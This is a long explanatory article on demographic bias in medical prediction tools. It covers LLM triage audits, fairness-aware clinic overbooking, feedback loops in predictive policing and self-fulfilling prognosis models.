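Between May and August 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. All four chatbots sometimes repeated discredited claims about race. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended a race-based kidney formula even when the question did not mention race. Race-based lung values appeared only in answers to questions that mentioned race.

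All four chatbots repeated false claims about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people, a belief that Hoffman and colleagues had found among medical students, but correctly answered that the two groups' brains do not differ in size. Omiye and colleagues suggest that tuning may have corrected the answers to some well-known racist claims, but the companies had not disclosed enough about how they trained the models for anyone to check.

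Some wrong answers did not appear in all five runs. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and five runs still have a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

For *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 conditions. For sarcoidosis, 97% of the patients were Black and 81% were Black women. For multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women, 96% of the patients whose sex was given were women. COVID-19 and colon cancer affect women and men about equally, but the patients GPT-4 invented for them were mostly men.

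Researchers gave 19 teaching cases to GPT-4, changed the patient's race and sex, and ran each version 25 times. The rank of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven cases. One patient was a sexually active teenager whose sore throat came from mononucleosis. GPT-4 put this diagnosis first every time for White patients, but in only 84% of runs for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs it put gonorrhea of the throat first.

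Some of the changes would not have affected care. For patients with a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher as diagnoses for women than for men, but it ranked the clot first for both.

The biases also varied in which groups they disadvantaged. GPT-4 recommended advanced scans 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients. It rated a heart stress test as highly important in 58% of runs for a woman and 71% for a man with the same symptoms. But its agreement that a patient was exaggerating pain, on a scale from 1 to 5, was higher for a White man (3.84) than for a Black man (2.76) or a Black woman (2.24), the reverse of the usual stereotype.

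Zack and colleagues also considered whether GPT-4 was making sensible use of how common each disease is in each group. GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher in the groups where that disease is more common, which is evidence against this possibility.

Other early studies had mixed results. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients, a pattern much like the spending gap behind the care-management score. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describes a study in which GPT-4's diagnoses were about equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups.

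### Nine models and 32 identities

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half invented.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that these recommendations did not match what doctors would have advised. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients.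 It describes the patterns as consistent across all nine models.

Income had a different effect. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. An extra scan is not always useful, but a patient's income is not a medical reason to order one.

When a model changes its advice because a patient is homeless, it is harder to tell whether the change is biased. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia whom she would otherwise send home to rest, whereas being gay is no reason to give someone with a broken ankle a psychiatric assessment.

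### Tests of newer models

Young and Matthews tested five newer models, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano, on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The two cases in each pair had the same symptoms and vital signs but differed in the patient's sex and first name. The models rated urgency on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use.

The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super changed its ratings most often, but the changes favored men and women almost equally. Gemini changed its ratings in only 11.7% of pairs, but it gave the woman the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as the man. Frequent changes show that a model is unreliable, but they show bias only when they disadvantage one group more often than the other. The study did not swap the patients' race.

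For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 960 answers from ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when it apparently ran on GPT-5-mini. In clear-cut cases that needed prompt care, the advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the test could have missed a large effect in either direction. The "White" versions did not mention race, so the test compared patients labeled Black with patients whose race was not stated.

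Other details mattered more. In borderline cases, adding a statement in which someone played down the symptoms, for example, raised the share of answers with a shifted urgency level from 3.3% to 13.3%. A stereotype could therefore affect advice through what family or friends say about a patient's pain, even if race itself doesn't change the model's answers.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the invented-patient test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 points for GPT-4. In a sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 chose patients on the basis that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures.

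This test exaggerates how wrong the models' knowledge is. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model describes the typical patient every time, all of its patients will be women. Such cases could still mislead students who practice on them, but they don't show that the model would misdiagnose a man.

Studies of treatment decisions also have conflicting findings about race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an emergency triage audit that used patients' actual outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful. Homelessness, age, substance use, psychiatric history and frequent visits led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. In another audit it describes, the recommended care became less aggressive as cases contained more stigmatizing language.

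None of the results in this section comes from a leading model of late 2026. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini were among their makers' cheaper models even when researchers tested them.

### Teams that agree on a biased answer

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this discussion removes bias. They used 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race, as in "a 47-year-old Black male". They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models were fairly small, with 14 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

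Before any discussion, 6.2% to 10.6% of the urgency ratings differed between the Black and White versions. When they differed, the Black patient usually received the more urgent rating.

| Model | Ratings that differed | More urgent for the Black version | More urgent for the White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
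| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Each row covers 1,440 comparisons, but these are the same 120 cases repeated 12 times. Some of the differences must also be random, though randomness would not explain why they point so consistently in one direction.

Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, exchanged views for two rounds, and then passed their ratings to the model acting as the senior doctor for a final step. Wang and colleagues tried four structures: every copy read all the others, each read its two neighbors in a ring, each read only the one before it in a chain, or all communicated through a central copy.

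The Black version got a more urgent rating on average in all 20 combinations of model and structure, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. With Qwen3 and full sharing, for example, 23 of 360 final ratings were more urgent for the Black version and 6 were more urgent for the White version. If each differed by one level, the gap is (23 − 6)/360, or 0.047.

Discussion can't be relied on to remove this gap, because all the copies share it. Write each copy's rating as the right rating plus a shared bias b and a random error e. The average of five ratings is then

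average = right rating + b + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅)/5.

Averaging partly cancels the random errors, but b remains. Real discussion is more complicated than averaging, and it shrank the gap in some combinations and widened it in others.

The bias was small compared with the models' ordinary mistakes. Their first ratings differed from the hospital's by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, at least ten times the largest racial gap. But unlike those mistakes, which can affect anyone, the bias systematically depends on race.

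When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their ratings, the final decision differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race, so a doctor who read them would not have found the difference.

### Prompts, masking and pooled identities

Telling a model to be fair is the simplest remedy, but the results are erratic. Prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in Omar's study, according to UCSF. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it generated too many Black and female patients for every disease. In the team experiment, telling every copy to set stereotypes aside widened the racial gap in 17 of 20 combinations. In Young and Matthews's study, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the answers of four of five models vary more with the patient's sex, and made all five agree less with the human ratings.

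The effect of masking, or removing identity from the text, depends on when it happens. Wang and colleagues removed race only at the final step, and the gap hardly changed. In one case, three of the five copies had rated the version with a Black patient one level more urgent before the discussion, and the other two then changed their ratings to match. The final step received five urgent ratings, which carried the bias forward even though the patient's race had been removed.

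Masking works much better before the model reads the case. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, Gemini's ratings changed in 0.5% of pairs instead of 11.7%, close to the 0.4% that changed when they repeated the same case. This drop is partly expected, because masking makes the two versions almost the same text. It doesn't prove that real women and men would get equal ratings, since their medications or the wording of their complaints may still differ. Agreement with the human ratings also fell by about 2%, and masking removes information that doctors sometimes need, such as whether a patient with abdominal pain could be pregnant.

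Wang and colleagues proposed giving each copy of a model in a team a different version of the same case. Four copies read about a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian patient, and a fifth reads the case without race. The copies then discuss the case, and the final step also uses the version without race. This cut the gap by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others, but widened it for three of the five models in the chain, where the views never fully mixed.

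Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because an ordinary team's gap is the difference between its final decisions about a Black and a White patient, while the mixed team's gap is the remaining disagreement between the copies that read the Black and White versions. The mixed team's final decision cannot depend on the patient's stated race, because the team reads the same five versions for every patient.

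Leaving race out of the case given to every copy provides the same guarantee, is simpler, and was about as accurate in the experiment. The researchers suggest their method could help when a record omits race but contains other clues to it, though they did not test this.

### More urgent care for Black patients

In hospitals, the bias has usually run the other way. Young and Matthews cite a study in which Black emergency patients received lower urgency ratings than similar White patients and waited longer. Black patients also get less pain relief, probably because doctors both underestimate their pain and undertreat the pain they recognize, according to Deb and Rodman's *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (2024).

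Tuning may have overcorrected the models, as in the example where t was larger than needed. The prompts against bias fit this explanation, since they pushed GPT-4 toward more Black patients and the teams toward even more urgent care for them. Or the models may have learned from medical writing that Black patients are often sicker or get treatment late, and so treat race as a sign of risk. Hispanic and Asian patients also got more urgent ratings than White patients in nearly every combination, so the explanation probably isn't specific to Black patients. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would help separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did so.

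The direction of the bias also depends on the decision. GPT-4 recommended fewer scans for Black patients in 2023, while the models Omar tested recommended more urgent care. An auditor who tested only one of these decisions could draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

Wang and colleagues regard a bias toward either more or less care as a harm, because more care is not always better. An unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can distract doctors from a physical illness. In triage, as on a transplant list, moving one patient forward makes someone else wait longer.

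However, in the same data, the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating the Black versions as more urgent brought them slightly closer to the hospital's ratings in four of the five models. Lowering those ratings to match the White versions would make the models fairer by one measure but slightly less accurate. It would be better to raise the ratings that are too low, whatever the patient's identity.

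A model's bias toward urgent care would offset a nurse's bias against it only if the two errors were about the same size and affected the same patients. No study here tested this.

### Looking for the association inside a model

If researchers could find where a model stores these associations, they might remove them without relying on prompts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used activation patching to look for them. A model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers. The researchers replaced some of these numbers while the model invented patients with hepatitis B, whom it usually described as Asian. Changes in an early layer and in several middle layers altered the patients' race. Changing neighboring layers together worked better, which suggests that the information is spread out and that deleting a single part would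 not remove it.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when a text mentioned Black patients, and also when clinical notes mentioned cocaine use or incarceration. Turning it off reduced the excess of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse, but did not reliably reduce bias when the model predicted risks from real clinical notes.

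Changing a model's internal numbers looks more promising. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which this improved fairness more reliably than retraining the model. But much of this research uses models far behind current ones. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), for example, examines a model from 2019. These methods also require access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders cannot use them on most commercial chatbots.

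## Clinic schedules that double-book the patients expected to miss

Most of the tools described so far get something wrong about a group of patients, such as how ill they are or how much oxygen is in their blood. Appointment software can correctly predict who is likely to miss a visit and still make one group wait longer, because of the goal the clinic sets for it.

### Predicting absences

A no-show is a patient who misses an appointment without telling the clinic. Worldwide, patients miss about 23% of appointments this way, according to *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, a review of trials by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) loses about 250,000 appointment slots a year to no-shows, according to Mace's *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (2021).

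Many clinics respond by overbooking, as airlines do. They give two patients the same time and expect one not to come. Some choose the slots at random, but software can choose them by estimating each patient's chance of missing the appointment. It learns from past appointments, and the most useful predictors include earlier no-shows and how far ahead the patient booked. MGMA's *mirror mirror on the wall will the patient show at all* describes how the health system Ardent replaced random overbooking with this method.

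*Preventing patient absenteeism*, a study using US Veterans Affairs records, estimated that predictive overbooking could have raised the use of clinic capacity from 62% to 97%, with only rare overflows. Fuller clinics can also see patients sooner, so giving up overbooking may make everyone wait longer for an appointment.

### Why the likeliest absentees share a slot

Suppose a clinic has two 30-minute slots left in the day and three patients to fit in. Patient A misses 10% of appointments, and patients B and C each miss 40%. One patient gets the first slot and the other two share the last one. If both come, one of them waits half an hour and the doctor finishes half an hour late.

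| Patients sharing the last slot | Chance that both attend | Average waiting | Average idle time | Average overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 36% | 10.8 min | 7.8 min | 10.8 min |
| A and either B or C | 54% | 16.2 min | 13.2 min | 16.2 min |

Putting B and C together is better on all three measures. Scheduling software usually minimizes a weighted sum of these measures, which researchers call the schedule cost, so it will produce this arrangement whatever the weights.

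Then A never waits, but B and C sometimes do. When B attends, C also attends 60% of the time, and each is equally likely to be seen first, so B has a 30% chance of waiting.

Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* that the slot after a shared one is also undesirable. If two patients with B's record share a slot and a third has the next one, there is a 36% chance that the clinic will be running late when the third arrives. Earlier research had shown that clinics are most efficient when they put the patients most likely to miss their appointments in shared slots and the slots right after them.

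The bias in this example comes from the scheduling objective, which counts a minute of waiting the same whoever waits, and so doesn't limit how much of the waiting one group does. The predictions are correct, since B and C do miss 40% of their appointments. The label is also the right one, unlike cost in the care-management score, because the clinic wants to know who will attend.

### Longer waits for Black patients

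Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this effect with data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's news report *Study*. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* describes a similar pattern in a review of records from 44 clinics, where African American patients missed appointments 1.8 times as often as White patients.

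By applying a state-of-the-art scheduling method to the clinic's data, the researchers calculated that Black patients would wait about 30% longer than the others. They did not measure actual waits, but INFORMS's press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) presents the 30% as something studies have found at doctors' offices.

Everyone who waits in a double-booked slot kept that appointment, though a clinic might argue that patients who often miss visits should bear the delays overbooking causes. Samorani and colleagues also argue that many Black patients miss visits because of obstacles rooted in past discrimination, such as poor transportation, and that giving them worse slots penalizes them for those obstacles. This argument is stronger for a patient whose bus didn't come than for one who forgot, but a record of no-shows doesn't distinguish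 between them.

### Changing what the schedule minimizes

Shanklin and colleagues tried four ways of closing the racial disparity. For each, they report how much of it remained and how much worse the schedule was than the standard one.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | About 30% | None |
| Same predicted risk for everyone | None | 14% |
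| No socioeconomic features | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Giving everyone the same predicted risk treats the groups alike but ignores real differences between patients, so both patients show up for more of the double-booked slots. Removing features such as zip code, marital status and employment status kept some of the benefit of prediction but made the predictions less accurate. It also left a gap between the groups, because the model still used past no-shows, which are related to race.

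The most successful method left the predictions alone and changed the objective. In simplified form, the standard software minimizes

a × (waiting of all patients) + b × (idle time) + c × (overtime),

where a, b and c are weights. The race-aware version replaces the first term with the waiting of whichever racial group expects to wait longest. If that group is Black patients, making White patients' waits even shorter no longer improves the result. The software can reduce the waiting term only by shortening Black patients' waits, until the two groups are about level.

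Equalizing waits probably reduces efficiency so little because many patients have similar chances of missing their appointments. Suppose the software replaces a Black patient who has a 40% chance of missing with a White patient who has a 38% chance. If the other person in the shared slot has a 40% chance of missing, the chance that both attend rises only from 36% to 37.2%. In a clinic where nearly all the patients likely to miss belonged to one group, fewer such swaps would be possible, and equalizing waits would reduce efficiency more.

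The race-aware objective equalizes average waits across racial groups, but individual waits can still differ. White patients who often miss appointments may wait longer than before, and within each group, those most likely to miss appointments can still get the worst slots. So a poor White patient without a car gains nothing from it. Minimizing the longest individual waits addresses that problem more directly, but it was less fair by race and less efficient. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, suggests in VCU's *Overbooked and Overlooked* that clinics also check for gaps by sex or other characteristics and adjust the objective accordingly.

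### UCSF and a commercial model

Samorani's team kept overbooking but made it fairer, while doctors at UCSF decided not to overbook by predicted risk at all. In January 2020, Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina published a case study of the no-show model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, included in its software. According to Mace, the model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class, religion and body mass index.

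UCSF rebuilt the model using only the patient's earlier no-shows and facts about the appointment, such as the day, the time and how far ahead it was booked. The new model performed about as well as Epic's, so at UCSF the personal features added almost nothing to its accuracy.

The doctors still objected to overbooking, because past no-shows can reflect the same disadvantages as the features they had removed. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* gives their example of a patient with obesity who has trouble getting around, arrives on time and finds the appointment double-booked. Murray also pointed out that when both patients come, the doctor has to rush to see them in the time meant for one, so their care may be worse.

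Epic has since improved its model, Murray said in 2021. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes an English hospital trust that bought a no-show model from a US company. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model after concerns about bias. Staff used the scores to decide which patients to phone first.

Real predictions can also be much less accurate than those in the worked example. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of Epic's model, which more than 142 health care organizations use, on 92,457 patients in Texas. The model's AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also overestimated the risk for patients it rated as likely to miss their appointments. If two patients share a slot because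 the software gives each a 40% chance of missing, but the true chance is 30%, both will come 49% of the time instead of the expected 36%.

For Black patients as a group, the model predicted about 14% fewer absences than occurred. That error would keep some Black patients out of double-booked slots in a clinic that overbooks by predicted risk, but it would leave some without help in a clinic that uses the scores to decide whom to help.

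### Using the prediction to offer help

UCSF used its model only for what Murray called "patient-positive" interventions, such as reminders, outreach or a paid ride to the clinic. In a pilot in 12 departments, no-shows fell by an average of 9% from the year before. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) notes that the pilot had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

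Randomized trials provide better evidence. Oikonomidi and colleagues found these effects when clinics gave extra help to patients with a high predicted risk:

| Help offered | Randomized trials | Change in no-shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder phone calls | 3 | 39% fewer (median) |
| An additional text message | 1 | 9% fewer |
| Calls from a patient navigator | 1 | 45% fewer |

A patient navigator is a trained staff member who answers patients' questions and helps with obstacles to attending. The text-message result is the most certain, because that trial covered 158,669 appointments. Many of the smaller trials had a high risk of bias. A drop in no-shows doesn't always mean more patients see a doctor. In one phone-call trial, attendance probably did not rise, and navigator calls led more people to cancel. Cancelling helps the clinic fill the slot but may leave the patient without care.

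Helping patients attend can also narrow a racial gap. In a randomized trial by Tarabichi and colleagues at a US health system serving many low-income patients, schedulers phoned people whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. Flagel reports that the no-show rate was 33% with the calls and 36% without them. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% and 42%, a larger reduction than average. The navigator trial found significant effects for White and African American patients but not for Hispanic or Asian patients, or for people on Medicaid, although some of these groups may have been too small to show an effect.

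Not every trial succeeded. In *From prediction to practice*, staff at an MRI department called 274 patients at high risk of missing their scans, and 21.9% of them missed their scans, compared with 22.0% of a control group. Patients who answered the phone missed fewer scans than those who didn't, but people who answer calls may be more likely to attend anyway.

The UCSF doctors recommended telehealth visits and help with transportation, but none of the trials in the review specifically tested either. Telehealth might not help everyone equally. UCSF found in 2020 that Black patients used it less than White patients did, and that patients who didn't speak English used it less than those who did.

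A clinic may not need predictions to offer reminders. In an earlier analysis, texting everyone reduced no-shows by 25% compared with no reminders. The 9% in the table isn't directly comparable, because that trial added a second reminder for patients who already received one. No trial had compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone. Predictions are more useful for help that a clinic can't afford to give everyone, such as navigators.

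A wrong prediction also does less harm when the clinic uses it to offer help. If the model rates a reliable patient as high-risk, she gets an unnecessary phone call, whereas in an overbooked clinic she might wait half an hour. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* recommends using predicted risk to offer support such as transportation and flexible scheduling, with safeguards against punitive use.

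Overbooking need not punish patients if those who risk a long wait choose to do so. In one endoscopy trial, researchers used predicted no-shows to offer other patients "fast track" appointments within two weeks instead of the usual wait of more than 30 days. Patients who accepted were given a morning or afternoon rather than an exact time, and might wait unusually long at the clinic. The odds of accepting were twice as high for Black patients as for White patients. The clinic ran about half an hour longer on those days, so the arrangement also burdened staff.

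### Do longer waits cause later absences?

Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* describes an hourly worker who skips an appointment because he can't afford the time off. The clinic then expects him to miss his next visit and double-books it, so the visit takes three unpaid hours instead of two. If he then skips the following appointment, the clinic's prediction has helped cause the absence. The Regulatory Review warns of the same vicious cycle for low-income patients.

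Researchers have measured only parts of this cycle. Black patients miss more appointments on average, past no-shows predict later ones, and efficient schedules give patients who are likely to miss appointments longer expected waits. The last step, that longer waits lead to more no-shows, is an inference. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an earlier abstract by Samorani, says only that a bad experience "may" reduce patients' engagement and increase no-shows.

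Data on existing patients can't easily show whether long waits cause no-shows. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* found that both no-shows and waits of more than an hour varied with family income at a children's hospital. Poverty could cause the no-shows even if the waits had no effect.

Even a strong effect might be hard to notice. Patient B attends 60% of appointments and has a 30% chance of waiting at each one attended, so B waits at 18% of all scheduled appointments. If each wait raised the chance of missing the next visit by 10 percentage points, B's average risk would rise by only 1.8 points. A clinic could detect this by randomly assigning patients with the same predicted risk to shared or single slots and comparing how many come to their next appointment.

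## Predictions that shape the data used to check them

If a clinic's long waits caused patients to miss later appointments, the clinic would be in a feedback loop, a process in which a tool's outputs change the data that people later use to train or judge it, or to build its successor. Researchers worry about these loops because a small bias could grow with each round. The clearest mathematical account of how this might happen concerns software that tells police where to patrol.

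### Patrol software and its own records

PredPol, the best-known patrol software, predicts crime much as a seismologist predicts aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the expected rate in the same area for a while. The software doesn't use race, but some of its records are incidents that officers discovered on patrol, and those records depend on where officers patrol.

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Some neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, the American Mathematical Society reports, and the software flagged those neighborhoods for extra patrols. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people, although public health data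 suggest that the two groups use drugs about equally.

When Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find additional crime in the places they were sent, the algorithm recommended those places more and more. HRDAG, a research group that worked on the simulation, writes in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this would happen even if the original records were representative.

No police department had used these predictions. The Markup (2021) later analyzed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to US law enforcement agencies, and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. These differences are good evidence about who got the patrols but weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because biased starting records would produce the same differences without one.

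*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this feedback loop mathematically. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 records from area A and 40 from area B. Each day one officer visits one area and adds one record there. If the officer always goes to the area with more records, nobody visits B, and after 100 days A has 160 of the 200 records, up from 60% to 80%.

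A more cautious department might choose the area at random each day, in proportion to the records. A then has a 60% chance of getting the next record, so its expected share tomorrow is

0.6 × (61/101) + 0.4 × (60/101) = 60%.

The same calculation applies every day after that, so A's expected share stays at 60% however much data the police collect. In any one city, the share will drift a little and then settle, most likely between 50% and 70%, with about a 2% chance of settling below half. In this version, the bias doesn't grow on average, but nothing corrects it.

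Small differences in crime matter more. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in another, patrolling in proportion to crime would send officers to the second area 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues proved that the random method eventually sends them to the second area all the time.

This can take a very long time, though. If both areas start with 50 records and the process follows its average path, the second area's share reaches 60% after about 7,000 records and 90% only after more than a trillion. Discarding old records makes the process much faster, and PredPol trains only on recent ones. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each round. They used estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighborhoods, where patrolling in proportion to crime would have sent 57% of officers to the one with more drug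 use. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there approached 100%.

Residents' crime reports limit this feedback because they don't depend on where police patrol. When these reports and the crimes police discover have equal weight, the formula by Ensign and colleagues sends about 60% of patrols to the neighborhood with more crime, close to the correct 57%. That result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in every neighborhood, but real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

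### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to discard some of the discovered incidents. The more often police visit an area, the more of its discoveries they should drop. If A gets 60% of patrols, the department keeps 40% of the incidents that officers discover there. If B gets 40%, it keeps 60%. With the same chance λ of finding a crime on each visit, the expected number of new records per day is

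A: 0.6 × λ × 0.4 = 0.24λ

B: 0.4 × λ × 0.6 = 0.24λ.

New records now arrive equally fast from both areas, as they should when crime is equal. After 900 more records, A would have about 510 of the 1,000, or 51%. If B really had more crime, its records would build up proportionally faster. The department only filters the software's input, so it doesn't need access to the code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the filtered predictions varied from run to run but centered on the correct ratio.

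The remedy corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If they search more people per visit in area A, they will find more crime there per visit, and the filtered records will still show A as the area with more crime.

### A prognosis that causes the death it predicts

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that researchers had described such loops in policing but had not yet observed them in health care. Medicine adds a complication because a treatment decision can change the outcome itself, whereas a patrol affects which crimes are recorded.

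van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and reserves treatment for patients with the best prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom treatment helped.

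Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumors:

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with a predicted survival above 50% | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment leads to twenty more deaths, but it also widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC. A hospital that checked only the AUC would consider the model a success.

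A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, using it did not change anyone's outcome. Either doctors treated patients as before, or they changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. But a hospital that found the model miscalibrated might retrain it on the new data. The retrained model would correctly predict 20% survival as long as the policy stayed the same.

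The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that lowers their risk to 15%. The drug prevents 25 heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, even though the AUC fell because doctors had used the predictions to prevent heart attacks.

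Predictions that shape the data used to check them can turn past neglect of a group into a reason for more neglect. If a hospital has treated a group badly, patients from that group will have died more often, and an accurate model will give them a worse prognosis. Doctors may then withhold treatment from them when it is scarce or seems futile. Some prognostic scores are meant to be used in roughly this way. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

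The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, but the lesson about accuracy doesn't depend on those details. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that US and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI rely mostly on predictive performance. They recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to a model and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups.

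### Retraining on patients the model has affected

Hospitals' equipment, treatments and patients change over time, so models go out of date. The usual advice is to retrain them on recent data. Two teams simulated what happens when a model's earlier predictions have affected those data.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied a harmful feedback loop using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston and a model that predicts death. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the doctor might believe it and offer comfort care instead of treatment. The patient then died, and the next version of the model trained on that death as a correct example.

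When doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate rose with each update. The AUC of a logistic regression model stayed stable, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while predicting a higher risk for nearly all of them. Earlier research on clean data had favored retraining on the past year alone, but with the feedback loop this was one of the worst methods, because it discarded the older records that the model had not affected. One type of model did better if it was never updated.

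It is extreme to assume that doctors always trust the model. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, a model with the simulation's starting false-positive rate of 20% would wrongly predict death for 180 of the other 900. If doctors always believed it, all 180 would die. Deaths would nearly triple, and any hospital would notice. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and the false-positive rate rose much more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time.

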